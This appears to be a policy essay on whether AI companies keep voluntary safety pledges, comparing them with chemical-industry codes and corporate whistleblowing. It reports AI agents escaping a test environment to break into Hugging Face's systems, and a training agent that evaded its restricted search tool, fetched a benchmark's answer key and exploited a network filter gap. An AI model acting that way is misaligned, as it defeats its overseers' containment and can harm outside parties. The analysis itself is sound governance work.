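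Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the same companies did well on accidents and badly on pollution because preventing accidents was cheap and paid for itself. Managers could achieve a lot by giving safety more attention, and workers had an obvious interest in cooperating. Fewer accidents also meant lower insurance costs and less legal liability. Cutting pollution often required expensive new equipment, and because the law did not limit many of the chemicals, companies gained little by releasing less of them. The programme may have helped mainly by getting managers' attention. Chief executives had to sign the annual self-assessments, and at quarterly regional meetings, executives from leading companies pressed laggards to follow the codes.

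On the pollution data alone, Responsible Care looks like a failure, but the accident data alone might have justified recommending it to other industries. It is therefore too simple to say that voluntary codes fail, or that compliance with them decays. The presidential commission on BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico did recommend that the drilling industry adopt a programme modelled on Responsible Care.

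The same reasoning suggests that AI companies will keep some promises better than others. A company has strong reasons of its own to keep its models from being stolen and its agents from damaging its own computers. It has less reason to spend money preventing harm that would fall mostly on strangers, especially if nobody could trace the harm to its model. A catastrophe could also cost far more than the company is worth, so the threat of having to pay compensation would reflect only part of the damage. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $5 trillion of harm could pay for at most a fifth of it.

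### When following the rules is not enough

When outcomes cannot be observed, judging companies by whether they follow the rules works only if the rules achieve their purpose. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In the familiar kind, policy-practice decoupling, a company adopts a policy but does not act on it, as when utilities joined the Climate Challenge and changed nothing. In means-ends decoupling, a company follows its policy but does not achieve the intended result, as when a chemical company has excellent paperwork and an auditor's certificate but pollutes as much as before.

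Wijen (2014) argues in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that it is hard to stop companies from pretending to comply with a standard and also give them the right rules. Wijen calls a field opaque if outsiders struggle to see what companies do, to work out which practices cause which results, and to measure those results. Companies in such a field can easily pretend to comply, so whoever writes the standard will want precise, uniform rules, strong incentives and a list of approved practices. But the field is also likely to be complicated and to vary from place to place, so precise, uniform rules will often be the wrong ones.

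Many sustainability standards, for example, ban child labour completely, a clear rule that is fairly easy to check. But critics of Fairtrade report that many small farmers feared the ban would reduce their families' income, and so their children's chances of going to school. Fixed fishing quotas have a similar weakness, because fish migrate. In both cases, a standard-setter could achieve perfect compliance and still fail to help the children or the fish. Wijen's examples illustrate the argument but do not test it, so they cannot show how often strict rules backfire.

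Frontier AI is opaque in all three ways. Much of the important work happens inside companies, nobody is sure which safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, and there are no catastrophes to count. Suppose a framework requires every model to pass a particular test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. An auditor can easily check whether a model passed, but the requirement gives the company a reason to train its models to pass. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game such tests. If it has, a company could comply fully while its models became more dangerous. By Anthropic's account, its old rule on retesting every three months had a milder version of this problem.

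AI companies could use Wijen's argument to excuse vague promises, although he also argues that vague wording makes companies more likely to adopt a standard only for show. He recommends writing the main rules with the whole problem in mind, encouraging companies to adopt the goal as their own, and allowing different standards for different circumstances. For example, a framework might require a company to explain in writing why a model is safe enough and let outsiders challenge the explanation. This requirement would be harder to satisfy with an empty routine than a fixed list of tests, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether the company had complied.

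### Checking the steps

Despite these limits, checks on what companies do have the advantage of many cases to examine. Suppose six companies each release four major models a year and promise to test every one, which makes 72 releases over three years. If auditors find that the companies tested all 72, the calculation used earlier for catastrophes gives an upper bound of about 4 percent on the rate of missed tests. If the companies really skipped one test in ten, auditors would be almost certain to find at least one breach. Three years is therefore long enough to judge whether companies do their tests, although it reveals almost nothing about catastrophes.

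Such checks can be done cheaply by phone. In 1992, an American campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, called 192 Responsible Care facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Li and colleagues recount that only 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered all nine questions. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, it found that only 25 percent of facilities would or could share the required information. The two surveys reported slightly different things, so they are poor evidence of a trend, but both found widespread non-compliance. By 1998 the association had begun to have members review one another, but those reviews were not audits and did not identify breaches.

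Nobody could easily do the same for AI promises as vague as those Stelling and colleagues found. Cotra thinks much of the current talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because companies do not make standard claims about risk that anyone could prove or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring how likely a model is to undermine human control. An auditor can confirm that a company wrote a risk assessment, but cannot yet reliably confirm that the assessment is right.

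More access would help with only part of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices, and several companies have already committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. But access is only a first step, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. An evaluator who can see everything still needs a standard to compare it with.

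### How companies respond to outside findings

Another possible substitute for outcomes is how a company responds when an outsider tells it about a danger. This is a closer substitute than whether a test took place, since testing is of little use if the company ignores the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, is the largest attempt to measure these responses. It covers 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, most of which did not identify a danger in a particular company's model.

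Casper and colleagues counted 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might be safety hazards by the standards of the developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. They found such a response in 25 cases and none in the other 154, or 86 percent. They also documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

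The 86 percent may include warnings that companies acted on, so it is not the share they ignored. A company might fix a problem quietly because publicity would help attackers or because its lawyers advised against admitting a fault. It might also announce a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator who prompted it. The scores for the White House commitments had the same weakness. But even if companies did fix most of these problems, outsiders could not distinguish them from companies that did nothing.

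This weakness would be easy to remove. The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. If companies had to reply in writing to every significant finding, even if only to explain why they disagreed, researchers could count the replies and check which promised fixes the companies had made. They would have dozens of cases a year to examine, far more than catastrophes would provide.

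### Near misses

Industries where disasters are rare can also learn from near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines as events that could have led to harm but did not. Near misses are more common than disasters and may have the same causes.

The most important AI example so far was a near miss that still did some real harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. The immediate consequences were limited,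 but Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

One such event can reveal more about a company's practices than years without a catastrophe. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored agents working on its internal coding platform, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. An auditor could have found this gap in advance by asking. After the incident, Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) that models had improved faster than the company expected, but also that there were things it could change internally. Many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many such incidents.

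Counts of near misses are a poor way to compare companies. Suppose one company has 20 near misses in a year and notices 90 percent of them, while another has 60 and notices 20 percent. If both report everything they notice, the careful company reports 18 and the careless one 12. A rise in one company's reports could likewise mean that its models have become more dangerous or that its monitoring has improved.

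Companies also choose what to reveal. The same OpenAI employee said that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more, the earliest from the previous October. It also promised to report future incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation, with no fixed limit for complex cases. Outsiders can check at least some of these deadlines, which makes the promise a good one by the standards of the frameworks. But although any employee may flag an incident, OpenAI still decides which ones qualify.

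Employees may also hesitate to report problems. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran cite a survey of crew members at Transocean, which operated the drilling rig in BP's 2010 oil spill. A few weeks before the blowout, 46 percent felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Any count of near misses at Transocean in those weeks would have been too low.

Independent investigations can correct some of this, if companies allow them. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 records of what the agents under investigation did, largely with the help of AI agents. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report, although they say they noted every important removal. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation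 or its plans to fix the problem, so the report is much better evidence about how the agents behaved than about whether the company had kept its promises. They also acknowledge that some of their decisions about drafting and redactions were affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their conclusions, but depending on companies for invitations weakens an investigator's position.

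In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), Zaheed Kara recommends requiring companies to report near misses, including those during training and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of the serious ones. He also recommends testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. This protection matters because a rule that only punished companies for what they reported would give them a reason to notice less. According to Booth, California and New York laws currently require companies to report only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below their threshold.

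### Neglect and fear

A risk that nobody can measure is easy to neglect. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, quotes the report in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). The report relies on anonymous employees and on emails that the newspaper saw. If it is accurate, OpenAI put its release schedule ahead of a danger that nobody could measure.

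On the other hand, people may work harder to avoid a disaster than to reduce a measurable nuisance. Even a purely selfish company should spend heavily on safety if it takes the risk seriously. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy a company worth $1 trillion, and its managers think the chance is 1 percent a year. A safeguard that halved this chance would be worth $5 billion a year to the shareholders. But if the managers think the chance is 0.01 percent, the same safeguard is worth only $50 million a year. Both estimates are far below the upper bound of 15 percent, so the companies' record cannot show which is right. Managers who prefer to spend less can believe the lower estimate for a long time without seeing any evidence against it.

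A near miss can change such beliefs quickly. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the break-in, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards) were still on hold in mid-August. Cotra notes that after that summer's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing this kind of training to improve safety. These steps were expensive for companies competing to advance quickly, and chemical companies rarely responded so abruptly to their industry's emissions figures.

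But OpenAI took these steps after the danger had become visible. Employees had warned about the same danger earlier, reportedly without effect. This suggests that fear motivates companies mainly when something has recently gone wrong. The evidence that Responsible Care reduced accidents is also strongest in the data that begin in 1988, four years after Bhopal. The lack of a significant effect between 1995 and 2010 could mean that the fear had worn off, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

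## Does fast capability change make pledges decay sooner?

Members of Responsible Care had about ten years, from October 1989 to the end of 1999, to implement every practice in its codes. Chemical technology changed slowly enough for that schedule to make sense, and researchers could follow the same plants under similar rules for a decade or more. AI developers wrote their first safety frameworks in late 2023, and by September 2026 OpenAI had a model at the highest level in its own framework.

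### From first framework to highest threshold

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. These protect against the theft and misuse of models that might help people make weapons, including biological ones. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and first treated a model as High under it in July 2025. The model was ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and OpenAI launched it with the safeguards that the framework requires for biological risks.

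In cybersecurity, OpenAI's models went from High to Critical, the top level, in seven months. The company deployed the first model it treated as High in February 2026 and designated a new model, Astra, as Critical on September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Date | Company's decision | Months since its first framework |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic first applies its ASL-3 safeguards | 20 |
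| July 2025 | OpenAI first treats a model as High in biology | 19 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI first deploys a model it treats as High in cybersecurity | 26 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI first designates a model as Critical, in cybersecurity | 33 |

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and exploited two more flaws that were previously unknown. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took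 full control of a hardened operating system.

The dates in the table depend on the companies' judgement as well as their models. Each company sets its own thresholds, chooses the tests and decides how much doubt it will tolerate. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said only that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. A less cautious company might have waited for proof, making its thresholds seem to arrive later. Even with a year's delay, though, these thresholds would arrive much faster than anything in the chemical industry's codes.

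### Costs that arrive early

A promise to act if a model becomes dangerous requires little of a company until it has such a model. In 2023, OpenAI could promise strict safeguards for Critical models with almost no sacrifice because it had no Critical models. By August 2026, the promise had become burdensome. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Many Astra projects stood idle while engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI also warned customers that the safety checks on Astra would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

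A company may regret its promise if these costs come much sooner than it expected. Suppose it values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, and promises a safeguard that will cost $100 million. If it expects to need the safeguard in ten years, the promise costs it 0.9¹⁰ × $100 million, or about $35 million in today's money. If it needs the safeguard in two years instead, the promise costs $81 million, and the company might never have made it at that price. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when its leaders thought they had a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. This fits the pattern, though the company gave other reasons.

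Fast capability change can also make pledges decay sooner even if companies are no less reliable. Suppose a company has a 20 percent chance of abandoning a promise each time keeping it becomes expensive. If keeping it becomes expensive once in five years, the promise has an 80 percent chance of surviving those five years. If it becomes expensive twice a year, the chance is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. A company in the second situation is just as reliable as one in the first, but it faces ten times as many temptations to break its promise and so would look much less trustworthy after five years.

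On the other hand, if a pledge becomes burdensome soon after it is made, people still remember it. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei ran OpenAI and Anthropic when the companies wrote their frameworks and still do, so neither can blame a predecessor for promising too much. Chemical executives in 1999 were implementing codes that their industry had written in 1989 in response to a 1984 disaster.

### Rules that go out of date

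Companies also have to revise their frameworks more often when the technology changes quickly. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. This made sense when the main worry was that customers would misuse a model after its release.

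When the agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical, so the rule on safeguards during development did not yet apply. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

In this case, OpenAI's practice went beyond its written commitments. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had rated only High. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, says that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It describes full safety cases as something to work towards, and says that OpenAI is still writing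 a framework to codify these practices.

Until it finishes, OpenAI could drop some of these practices without changing a word of its framework, and a researcher who compared successive versions of the text, as Zhu did, would not notice. Judging OpenAI only by the old text could also lead to the opposite error, giving it no credit for monitoring that the text never required.

Fast change also gives companies a ready excuse to weaken their pledges. A chemical company that wanted to loosen its pollution practices every year would have had trouble explaining what had changed. An AI developer can nearly always point to something new, and often that will be a good reason to revise its pledge. This makes it harder to tell an honest correction from a retreat, even for people who read every revision.

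### When the future counts for less

Some people in the industry expect AI to improve so quickly that one company could soon gain a lasting lead. A company that believes this has less reason to protect its reputation for later years. In the repeated game from the comparison of small and large industries, the company keeps its pledge only if *p* × *d* × *b* / (1 − *d*) is at least as large as the gain from breaking it, where *d* is the present value of a dollar received in the next period.

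One can also read *d* as the chance that the race is still undecided a year later. If the company thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that someone wins for good, after which the pledge no longer matters, *d* is 0.9. If it thinks the chance is 50 percent, *d* is 0.5. With 90 percent of breaches detected and *b* equal to 1, the largest gain it will resist is then

0.9 × 0.5 × 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.9

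This is a ninth of the 8.1 that the more patient company would resist.

| Value of *d* | Largest gain resisted if others detect 90% of breaches | Largest gain resisted if others detect 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

In this model, a patient company that hides most of its breaches is more reliable than an impatient one that hides hardly any. Even if every breach were detected, the impatient company, with *d* at 0.5, would still break its pledge for any gain worth more than one year of the pledge's benefits. The advantage AI pledges get from having few, famous signatories could therefore disappear if those signatories think the race is nearly over.

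The calculation assumes that a breach has no consequences for a year. In a fast industry, competitors and customers might react sooner. If they reacted within three months, the impatient company would resist a gain of about 1.2 instead of 0.9, which is a small improvement.

A more serious objection is that the model leaves out the risk of accidents. A company that expects extremely powerful AI within two years should expect the accidents by then too. If an accident would hurt the company badly, it has a selfish reason to be careful that does not depend on its reputation. The model also assumes that the winner of the race faces no further consequences, but governments and courts might still punish it for how it won.

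Nobody has measured *d* for an AI company, and executives' public remarks about the future are poor evidence of it. Companies' actions when a promise conflicts with a release are better evidence.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. These interruptions are evidence that a pledge can hold under pressure if OpenAI's framework required them, but if an incident prompted them, they show only that OpenAI reacts when something has gone wrong.

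The framework had the most influence on August 7, when OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. That is a fair reading, although the framework requires only the safeguards, and work has to wait only if they are not ready. OpenAI arguably acted before it had to, because the rule applies when a model reaches the Critical threshold and the company had concluded only that Astra might have done so.

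OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as it announced on August 18. The Hugging Face break-in seems to have mattered more in this case. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down, and stressed that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. But in September it said it had paused for two weeks after the incident to secure its training systems. The pause also covered models other than Astra, the only one OpenAI suspected of being Critical. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the company's first halt to July, before it had reached its conclusion about Astra. If that is the same pause, the Critical threshold cannot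 have triggered it.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28. Four days later, it announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

The next pause followed a September 20 incident in which an agent in training was trying to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent wrote code to query other search engines directly when its search tool returned irrelevant results. That failed. It then worked out that the task might come from a published benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's questions and scoring program from the stored copy, and looked for the answer there. It also found a gap in the system that filters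 internet addresses and used that gap to reach a public chatbot.

OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training that model, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. According to Condon, the company decided on the wider halt on September 25, a few hours after disclosing that it was reviewing other incidents in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on government websites. The wider halt may therefore have lasted only about six days.

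An incident prompted this pause, but a written safety case also played a part. OpenAI explained that its safety case for the training had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Once the agent did so, the argument for continuing no longer held. Without a written assumption, the company could more easily have treated the episode as a minor fault, repaired the filter and carried on. A safety case can therefore make a promise to stop more precise by listing in advance what would have to go wrong. The public framework did not yet require a safety case for training.

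These pauses are evidence of restraint. No regulator ordered them, and President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI gave up training time while its competitors carried on. According to Axios, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, so OpenAI could not assume its closest rival would stop too.

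However, each pause was short. A company's decision to pause some of its training for two weeks is weak evidence of what it would do if safety required a year. OpenAI also had other reasons to pause. After the break-in, lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and another serious incident could have harmed OpenAI far more than the delay.

OpenAI also decided for itself when Astra's safeguards were sufficient. It announced that the model might be Critical and, only 25 days later, that the safeguards were sufficient. Under the framework, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, but senior management can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Some of the evidence was encouraging. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to do so 56 percent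 of the time, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59 percent for Sol, but the framework does not specify whether that rate is high enough.

The September incident suggests that OpenAI had at least partly misjudged its progress. On August 18 it had written that its new network controls should prevent a single compromised program from reaching the internet. Just over a month later, a gap in one filter let an agent reach it. OpenAI found the problem and stopped, so the incident does not mean it broke its promise. But a company with only weeks to build safeguards for a model far more capable than the last can sincerely try to comply and still fall short.

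### Limits that move with capability

If fixed rules go out of date within three years, companies could write rules that change as models improve. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed rules of this kind on November 30, 2026. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the limits would rise as confidence in safety improved and as people became more capable. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model.

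Shared limits would also mean that companies lose less by holding back. OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. If every leading developer has to stop at the same point, none loses its place by stopping. This would help with impatience too, because breaking the pledge is most tempting for a company that thinks a short lead could decide the race.

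To apply such a limit, developers need a common measure of capability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the *n* tokens that actually came next the probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

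A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. A better model would give the correct tokens higher probabilities and have a lower perplexity. The measure takes little compute and has no maximum score, unlike ExploitBench, on which Astra already scores 100 percent.

However, a company could manipulate this measure, and one that wants to stay below a limit has an incentive to make its model look worse than it is. One simple way would be to use larger tokens. Suppose a model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one quarter, for a perplexity of 4. If it treated the whole word as one token with a probability of one sixteenth, its perplexity would be 16, although it predicts the word exactly as well as before. Developers could prevent this by measuring predictions per character.

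A harder problem to fix is that a limit on perplexity could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI had paused this kind of training in August because of its risks. The limit could therefore do more harm than good by restraining the safer part of training and encouraging the more dangerous part.

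Using other tests alongside perplexity, as OpenAI proposes, would reduce both problems, but developers would then have to agree on what to do when the results conflicted.

The proposal also leaves open where the first limit would be and how a company would show that it had passed the safety check. A rule that changes with capability needs someone to decide when to change it. If the developers decide, they will face the most pressure to raise a limit just as their models approach it, and they will usually have new safeguards to cite as a reason. They could raise each limit before their models reach it and comply with the pledge for years without ever slowing down.

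## Do employees hold AI companies to their promises?

If an AI developer raised a safety limit just before its next model reached it, outsiders would see the new limit and a plausible reason for it, but the staff who had tested the model could tell whether the reason was honest. They also know things that safety frameworks don't include, such as whether the company cut any tests short to meet a release date.

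AI employees may also have more leverage than chemical workers had, because a company that breaks a safety promise risks losing people it cannot easily replace. Few people can train or evaluate frontier models, and those who can are able to change employers. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, had previously worked at Anthropic, the British government's AI safety institute and Apollo Research, which studies whether models behave as intended. Many employees also care about safety for its own sake. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's earlier employees came from AI research or safety communities, when the company was a non-commercial laboratory.

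But several things have to happen before an employee's knowledge affects what a company does. The employee has to notice a shortfall, know that it breaks a promise, and raise it with someone. Managers then have to listen, or the employee has to go public. If the matter becomes public, somebody has to act against the company, such as customers who leave or a regulator that opens an inquiry. Even if each of these five steps had an 80 percent chance of success, all five would succeed only about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵).

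Employees are more likely to expose a broken promise if many of them know about it. Suppose 20 employees know, and each has a 5 percent chance of speaking out. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. But they probably watch one another. If they see a colleague lose a job after speaking out, and the chance for each of the 20 falls to 1 percent, the chance that at least one speaks drops to 18 percent.

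### Who exposes corporate fraud?

The best benchmark comes from research on fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles on each case to identify who first exposed it. The company's own managers or board exposed 64 cases. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17 percent, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 percent, journalists and industry regulators 13 percent each, and auditors 10.5 percent.

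The 17 percent is a share of the frauds that came to light. It does not show how often employees who see a fraud report it, because nobody can count the frauds they kept quiet about. It may also understate employees' role, since they may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists.

Most of the employees who spoke out suffered professionally. In 37 percent of the 27 employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous (the paper's introduction puts this at 45 percent). Of the 17 whose names became known, 14 (82 percent) said they lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The lawyer of James Bingham, a whistleblower at Xerox, said "he'll never get a job in Corporate America again." Employees who stayed silent may have expected even worse treatment.

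Financial rewards clearly made employees more likely to expose fraud. Under an American law on fraud against the government, a whistleblower can collect 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Such cases are common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Three of the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The rewards did not seem to encourage baseless claims, as a smaller share of suits were frivolous in healthcare than elsewhere.

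Legal protection did less to encourage employees to report fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made it harder to dismiss those who did, but the share of exposed cases that employees brought to light fell from 18 to 13 percent afterwards. Dyck and colleagues had little data from after the change, and the share would have fallen anyway as auditors became more active. Still, they suggest that letting whistleblowers keep their current jobs does little to make up for being ostracised.

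Employees of AI companies are in much the same position as those outside healthcare, because nobody pays them for exposing a broken safety pledge. Unlike employees who expose fraud, they may also have no prosecutor to turn to, because breaking a voluntary promise is often legal. But a safety researcher may find another job more easily than Bingham did, provided that rival companies don't see a whistleblower as a risk.

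### OpenAI's exit terms, May 2024

The first major test of whether AI staff could speak freely came in May 2024, when the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had departing employees sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* recounts that the reporter had seen the agreement and wrote that it lasted for life, and that a former employee would violate it even by acknowledging that it existed. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose shares they had already earned.

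Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then obtained company documents containing the equity terms, which Altman and other senior executives had signed, according to Gizmodo. Business Insider reported that one dated from April 2023. Altman's signature weakens his claim that he did not know about the provision, though it does not prove that he had read it.

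On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed a non-disparagement agreement. It also released most of them from the agreement and promised to remove the non-disparagement wording from its exit papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release people whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them.

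In this case every step worked, and the process took about a week. The terms were in writing, which left little room to argue about what they meant, and the documents leaked. OpenAI lost little by dropping the terms, and keeping them would have made it harder to hire. Few safety promises have all these features. Dropping the terms removed one obstacle to reporting carelessness at OpenAI, but it did not make the company more careful with its models.

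In the same month, Fortune reported that OpenAI had not given the promised computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this themselves, because they cannot see how a company allocates its computing power.

### The "Right to Warn" letter, June 2024

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have little obligation to share it. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they argued, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because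 those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. No agreement may stop staff from criticising the company over risks, and the company may not punish such criticism by withholding money they have earned.
2. Staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Staff may also raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
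4. If other routes have failed, the company will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks.

The signatures illustrate the problem. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, while five of the seven who had left gave their names. The only current employee of any company to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

The signatories disclosed very little about what the companies had done, which made it difficult for anyone to punish the companies for any breach. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the press coverage. Daniel Kokotajlo, an organiser of the letter who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Platformer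 suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why there were so few specific complaints. Another reason may be that there was not much to break yet, since OpenAI's safety framework was only six months old.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the July 2026 break-in were much more specific. They described a real weakness in emails to managers who could fix it, but by their account the managers did not act on the warnings.

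The employees may also have had no promise to cite, because the framework's rule on safeguards during development did not yet apply to any OpenAI model. They could call the monitoring inadequate, but would have found it harder to show that it broke the framework. Vague or narrow promises weaken scrutiny by employees as well as outsiders, because people can make a stronger complaint if they can quote the company's own words.

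The warnings became public only on September 29, when The New York Times described the emails. By then the break-in had been public for about two months, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training. The article did include new employee accounts of who was responsible. According to a Chinese summary, Ifeng's *OpenAI employees' earlier warnings were ignored* (2026), employees told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved.

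Outside researchers who found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages and ChatGPT users' conversations also said the company dismissed them at first. OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

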